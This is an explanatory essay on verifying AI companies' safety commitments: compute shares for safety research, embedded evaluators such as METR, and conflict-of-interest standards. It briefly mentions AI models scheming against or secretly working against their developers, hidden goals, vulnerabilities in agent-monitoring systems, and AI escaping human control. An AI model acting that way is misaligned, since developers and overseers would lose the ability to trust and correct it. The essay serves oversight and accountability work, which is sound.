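The company could say it had exceeded a 20% target while a critic accused it of using 2%, and both would have calculated correctly under different definitions of safety research. If the company published a separate figure for each type of work, readers could apply their own definition.

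Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule that would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to classify unclear cases as capabilities research, because companies may relabel their work to get around a limit.

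Both proposals are meant to help slow AI progress, and a strict rule makes sense for that purpose. But the rule would be too strict as a measure of safety effort, because it would exclude a study that uncovered hidden goals in a model if the study also happened to make training faster.

### An auditable version

Dean and Larsen's proposal would supply most of what OpenAI's promise lacked:

1. The company logs all its computing work in GPU-hours, and converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of hours on Nvidia's H100 chip.
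2. AI systems and people sort the work into categories, such as serving customers, capabilities research and other research.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

The random sample is a good idea because a company that relabeled product work as safety would risk embarrassment. Dean and Larsen also want the figures to appear where misreporting has legal consequences, such as in financial disclosures. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, an auditor could expose a company that claimed 20% and used 4%, but could not reliably tell 4% from 7%.

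OpenAI could have done a simpler version in 2023. It already divided its computing power in a quarterly budget, so it could have published the safety team's share without building a new system. If OpenAI was worried that competitors would learn something about its plans from the figure, it could have reported the share after a delay.

A promised share also leaves open where the computing power comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from customers or from capabilities research. Only the second option delays more capable AI, which gives safety researchers more time. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if AI development goes ahead at full speed. Moving a large amount of computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts this to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested plan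 that also slows capabilities research.

These probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they illustrate why timing matters. A company could keep a promise like OpenAI's by providing most of the computing power in the fourth year, when it could be too late to be much use.

### What companies publish now

The clearest recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in a September 2026 analysis that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power from July 13 to July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by a certain date. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cautioned that the share does not measure its total safety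 effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model.

A single week can also mislead. If the end of a large training run halved Anthropic's research use, the safety share would double to 12% with no increase in safety work. Still, 6% is unflattering for a company that advertises its concern for safety, so Anthropic is less likely to have chosen the week or the definition to look good. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. The company has not promised to reach any particular share.

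In February 2026, Anthropic added a safety roadmap with goals to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy. One goal was to keep central records of its most important AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. That goal is specific enough to be judged met or missed, but only by someone with access to the records. Anthropic called these public goals rather than hard commitments and said it would grade its own progress.

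Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a broader document, which the company will publish annually to assess its progress toward five aims. The first is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". The report ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), an outsider, headed a section of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". Without an agreed test for "solved", Anthropic and its critics can reach opposite conclusions about its progress on this aim.

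Google DeepMind described its approach to AI safety in a long 2025 paper. The paper focuses on preventing people from misusing AI and preventing AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explains which lines of research might help with each. Other researchers can dispute the reasoning, but the paper gives no deadlines or spending figures, so outsiders have no target to check the company against.

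In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI set a deadline of July 2027 for solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It said in a footnote that success would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem had been solved. Outsiders could test whether that community was convinced by surveying researchers, without access to OpenAI's data.

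## Anthropic, METR and the dispute over independent evaluators

Outsiders could not check how OpenAI used its computing power because nobody they trusted could see inside the company. In the fall of 2026, leading AI companies began to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, but critics say its staff, donors and friendships tie it too closely to the companies. Evaluators mostly check a company's claims about its models, and rarely check whether it is studying the right risks.

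### From a pledge to an office

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei compares the plan to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

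Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That commitment is weaker than Amodei's promise, because a company can hire an auditor without giving it the access an employee has. On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

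Anthropic's first announced partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

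On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. It listed two main requirements for evaluators. They need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and they need independence, which means owning no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describe the terms:

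- *Access.* Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.
- *Publication.* METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- *Redaction.* Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models.
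- *Comment.* METR can describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's earlier terms were much worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but if it had blocked a harsher review, outsiders might never have known the review existed. Giving up the veto is therefore a real concession, and a company that mainly wanted praise would have had good reason to keep it.

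### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

On November 5, METR published its first high-access assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

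METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's internal central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

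No outsider could have made that comparison without seeing the private report. The comparison is also better evidence of METR's independence than the main finding, which was alarming for anyone worried about safety but may have appealed to investors, and Anthropic listed its shares two weeks later.

However, the public had to take much of the assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know roughly how much is missing. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another reader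 might have interpreted it differently.

Reports can easily leave out these details. AP (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group", although critics had been disputing METR's independence for weeks.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to invite them. But it argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September 12 promise because they do not give the assessors an employee's level of access.

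OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord. OpenAI called them a first phase, so it could still keep Altman's promise later.

### The rules evaluators wrote for themselves

METR takes no payment from the leading AI companies, but it does accept free tokens (the units in which model use is sold) and used those from Anthropic mostly to analyze data. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, staff should write down every potential conflict in full and then imagine publishing the list. METR has a problem if a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test and argues that METR and similar groups fail it.

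The test is based on the right question, but METR's own staff have to guess the answer. People who work for years in a small field may stop noticing ties that would surprise an outsider. METR could show the full list to a few dozen people from other professions, such as auditors and medical editors, and publish their answers.

Other evaluators have different rules about money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally charges a fair market price for its work, never accepts payment that depends on the result, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company being evaluated. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, allows paid evaluations but had not done any when it last updated its policy. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth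 of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

An evaluator that charges Anthropic might lose a customer after a harsh report. Refusing company fees avoids that risk, but the evaluator still needs funding, and if it relies on donations, it may depend on people who became rich by working for Anthropic or investing in it.

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 evaluation groups. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the Forum published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators fill in the standard's checklist for each assessment. In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under the letter, evaluators must control their own reports, and AI companies cannot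 own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. Accenture, which helps businesses adopt AI, might not qualify if it earns much from work involving Anthropic's models.

### AEF-1 beside a medical journal's policy

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman, who also criticized Meta's election study, compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long. The policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use, is about one page long, plus a standard form for authors. The table compares the two.

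| Subject | AEF-1 | Medical journal editors |
|---|---|---|
| Control (2.2) | The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organization or finances | Authors should avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with the analysis or publication |
| Conflict policy (2.3) | Each evaluator publishes and follows its own | The journal sets one policy for all authors |
| Disclosure (2.4) | Evaluators disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Authors disclose ties to anyone whose interests the paper could affect |
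| Competitors (2.4, item 3) | Evaluators disclose a competitor's stake in them | The same general rule covers competitors |
| Employment (2.4, item 5) | The checklist asks whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time | The form covers the past 36 months |
| Family and friends (2.4) | The standard mentions shares held by a spouse, partner or dependent | The policy mentions personal relationships and rivalries in general |

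The clearest gap is in the employment question. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR's checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment because the person did not work for Anthropic yet. Bak-Coleman also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. That report's checklist omits his old job, but a three-year rule would have covered it.

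Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor's stake is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but does not bar it from the work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter with the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

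The comparison is slightly unfair to AEF-1, because its general rule on disclosure could cover a job offer or a former employer even though the checklist doesn't ask specifically about either. Medical journals also rely mainly on disclosure, so an author in job talks with a drug company could usually still publish. But a general rule leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant, and a specific question would be easy to add.

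### Friends, donors and the next invitation

Gyges objects mainly to METR's social ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR was one of the groups that investigated. A spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

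The donors are harder to assess. METR grew out of a nonprofit that had received money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested early in Anthropic and later moved their stake into a nonprofit. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million from a program at RAND, a research organization, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR's *Updates* has since reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so METR may now depend less on any one donor.

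Gyges also doubts that METR is big enough. It had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic has thousands. The assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks. That may be enough to answer one question about the speed of research, but not to monitor a company.

Anthropic decides whether METR can come back. An evaluator in that position could report every number honestly and still soften its language to avoid losing access. Bank supervisors do not face this pressure, since a bank cannot send them away for writing a critical report. Gyges is right that Amodei's comparison with banking makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, but goes too far in calling it a malicious lie. Amodei presented embedded evaluators as a voluntary step, and nothing that Gyges cites shows an intent to deceive.

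METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight.

### How good are the replies?

The critics know about many of these ties because METR disclosed them. Gyges quotes METR on its social ties and praises its candor, and Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's account of the assessment. An evaluator trying to hide its conflicts would have disclosed neither. Still, disclosure does not remove the temptation to please a future employer. METR could have taken the person in job talks off the project, or explained why it needed them, as the US drug regulator does when it grants a financial waiver.

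AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to testing their models. This is partly true. According to METR's list of updates, its staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents and found new vulnerabilities in both. Few outsiders could do that, but some tasks don't need an AI specialist. An accounting firm could review METR's conflicts of interest, as Gyges suggests, and a statistician from another field could check its estimates.

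The best reply is METR's record of criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic discussed the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Three months later METR's staff began their high-access assessment inside Anthropic, so criticism has not so far stopped Anthropic from inviting METR back.

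This record matters a good deal, but METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning more than its decisions. In November METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, and it may be right. A skeptic would learn more from how Anthropic responded if METR concluded that the company should withdraw a profitable model. Companies can also invite sincere evaluators whose views they already find reasonable, a selection effect like the one in research funding. If they never invite harsher groups, there is no record of a refusal.

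Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary efforts were good but depended on "their goodwill". Fixed-term contracts that the companies could not cancel after a critical report would reduce that dependence.

### Checking claims is not checking priorities

All of this concerns whether evaluators can judge a company's models fairly. They could do that perfectly without assessing whether the company is researching the right problems.

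The most detailed plans for outside assessment start from a company's own claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims, focusing on models that secretly work against their developers. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, likewise describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, or to add expertise. A specific claim gives the evaluator something to test. But a company makes no claims about a risk it has never studied, so an evaluator who works only from claims will not notice the omission.

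Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the difficulty is more basic, because AI companies rarely make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that the public does not have to rely on an evaluator's private judgment. Her argument applies even more strongly to research priorities, because no benchmark could confirm that a company's safety research covers the most important risks.

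The choice of evaluators can also limit which questions are investigated. Anthropic has invited METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture. None of them specializes in, for example, how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to embed several organizations covering a range of "priority risk areas", but a company that picks the organizations has a lot of influence over which areas count as priorities.

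Anthropic's description of the job leaves room for more. It says embedded evaluators can follow the company's decisions, talk to its staff and identify blind spots. To judge whether a research agenda is self-serving, a reviewer would need to see at least five things:

1. *Rejected proposals.* These are the safety projects that staff suggested and managers turned down, with the reasons that managers gave at the time. Outsiders learned that Meta had refused some of its academics' ideas only because an observer was watching.
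2. *Resources for each topic.* The reviewer would need staff numbers and computing power for each line of safety research, including requests for more that managers refused.
3. *The company's own ranking of risks.* It should date from before the company set its research budget, so that nobody could adjust it to fit.
4. *Unpublished results.* These would reveal whether the company tended to end or hide projects after bad news.
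5. *The decision-makers' interests.* A manager who is also responsible for a product's revenue has a reason to avoid research that could delay it.

Suppose a company privately ranks hidden goals in its models as the most serious risk, emotional dependence on chatbots second, and users tricking the model into breaking its rules fifth. It assigns 15 researchers to hidden goals, none to emotional dependence and 60 to stopping users from tricking the model. Business customers want models that are hard to trick, so a reviewer would suspect a commercial motive. The company might answer that this problem takes more labor, or that universities can study emotional dependence without its help. A reviewer with access to the planning documents could check whether anyone had given those reasons before the reviewer asked.

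METR has already seen some of the necessary data, because it studied Anthropic's headcount and computing power. Publishing the results could be harder, since Anthropic considers its computing data commercially sensitive. But percentages reveal less to a rival than totals do, and Anthropic has published an estimate of the share it devotes to safety. A reviewer could report the share for each topic and describe rejected proposals in general terms.

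METR's ties would matter more in a review like this than they did in its November assessment. Other researchers can criticize its method for estimating the speed of progress, and METR reported that its benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on analytical choices. They can't check a judgment about priorities in the same way. A reviewer who shares Anthropic's view of which dangers matter most would probably find its agenda sensible even without trying to favor the company. Critics who think the whole field shares the same blind spots would therefore learn little from METR's approval, but they could learn a lot from the list of rejected proposals.
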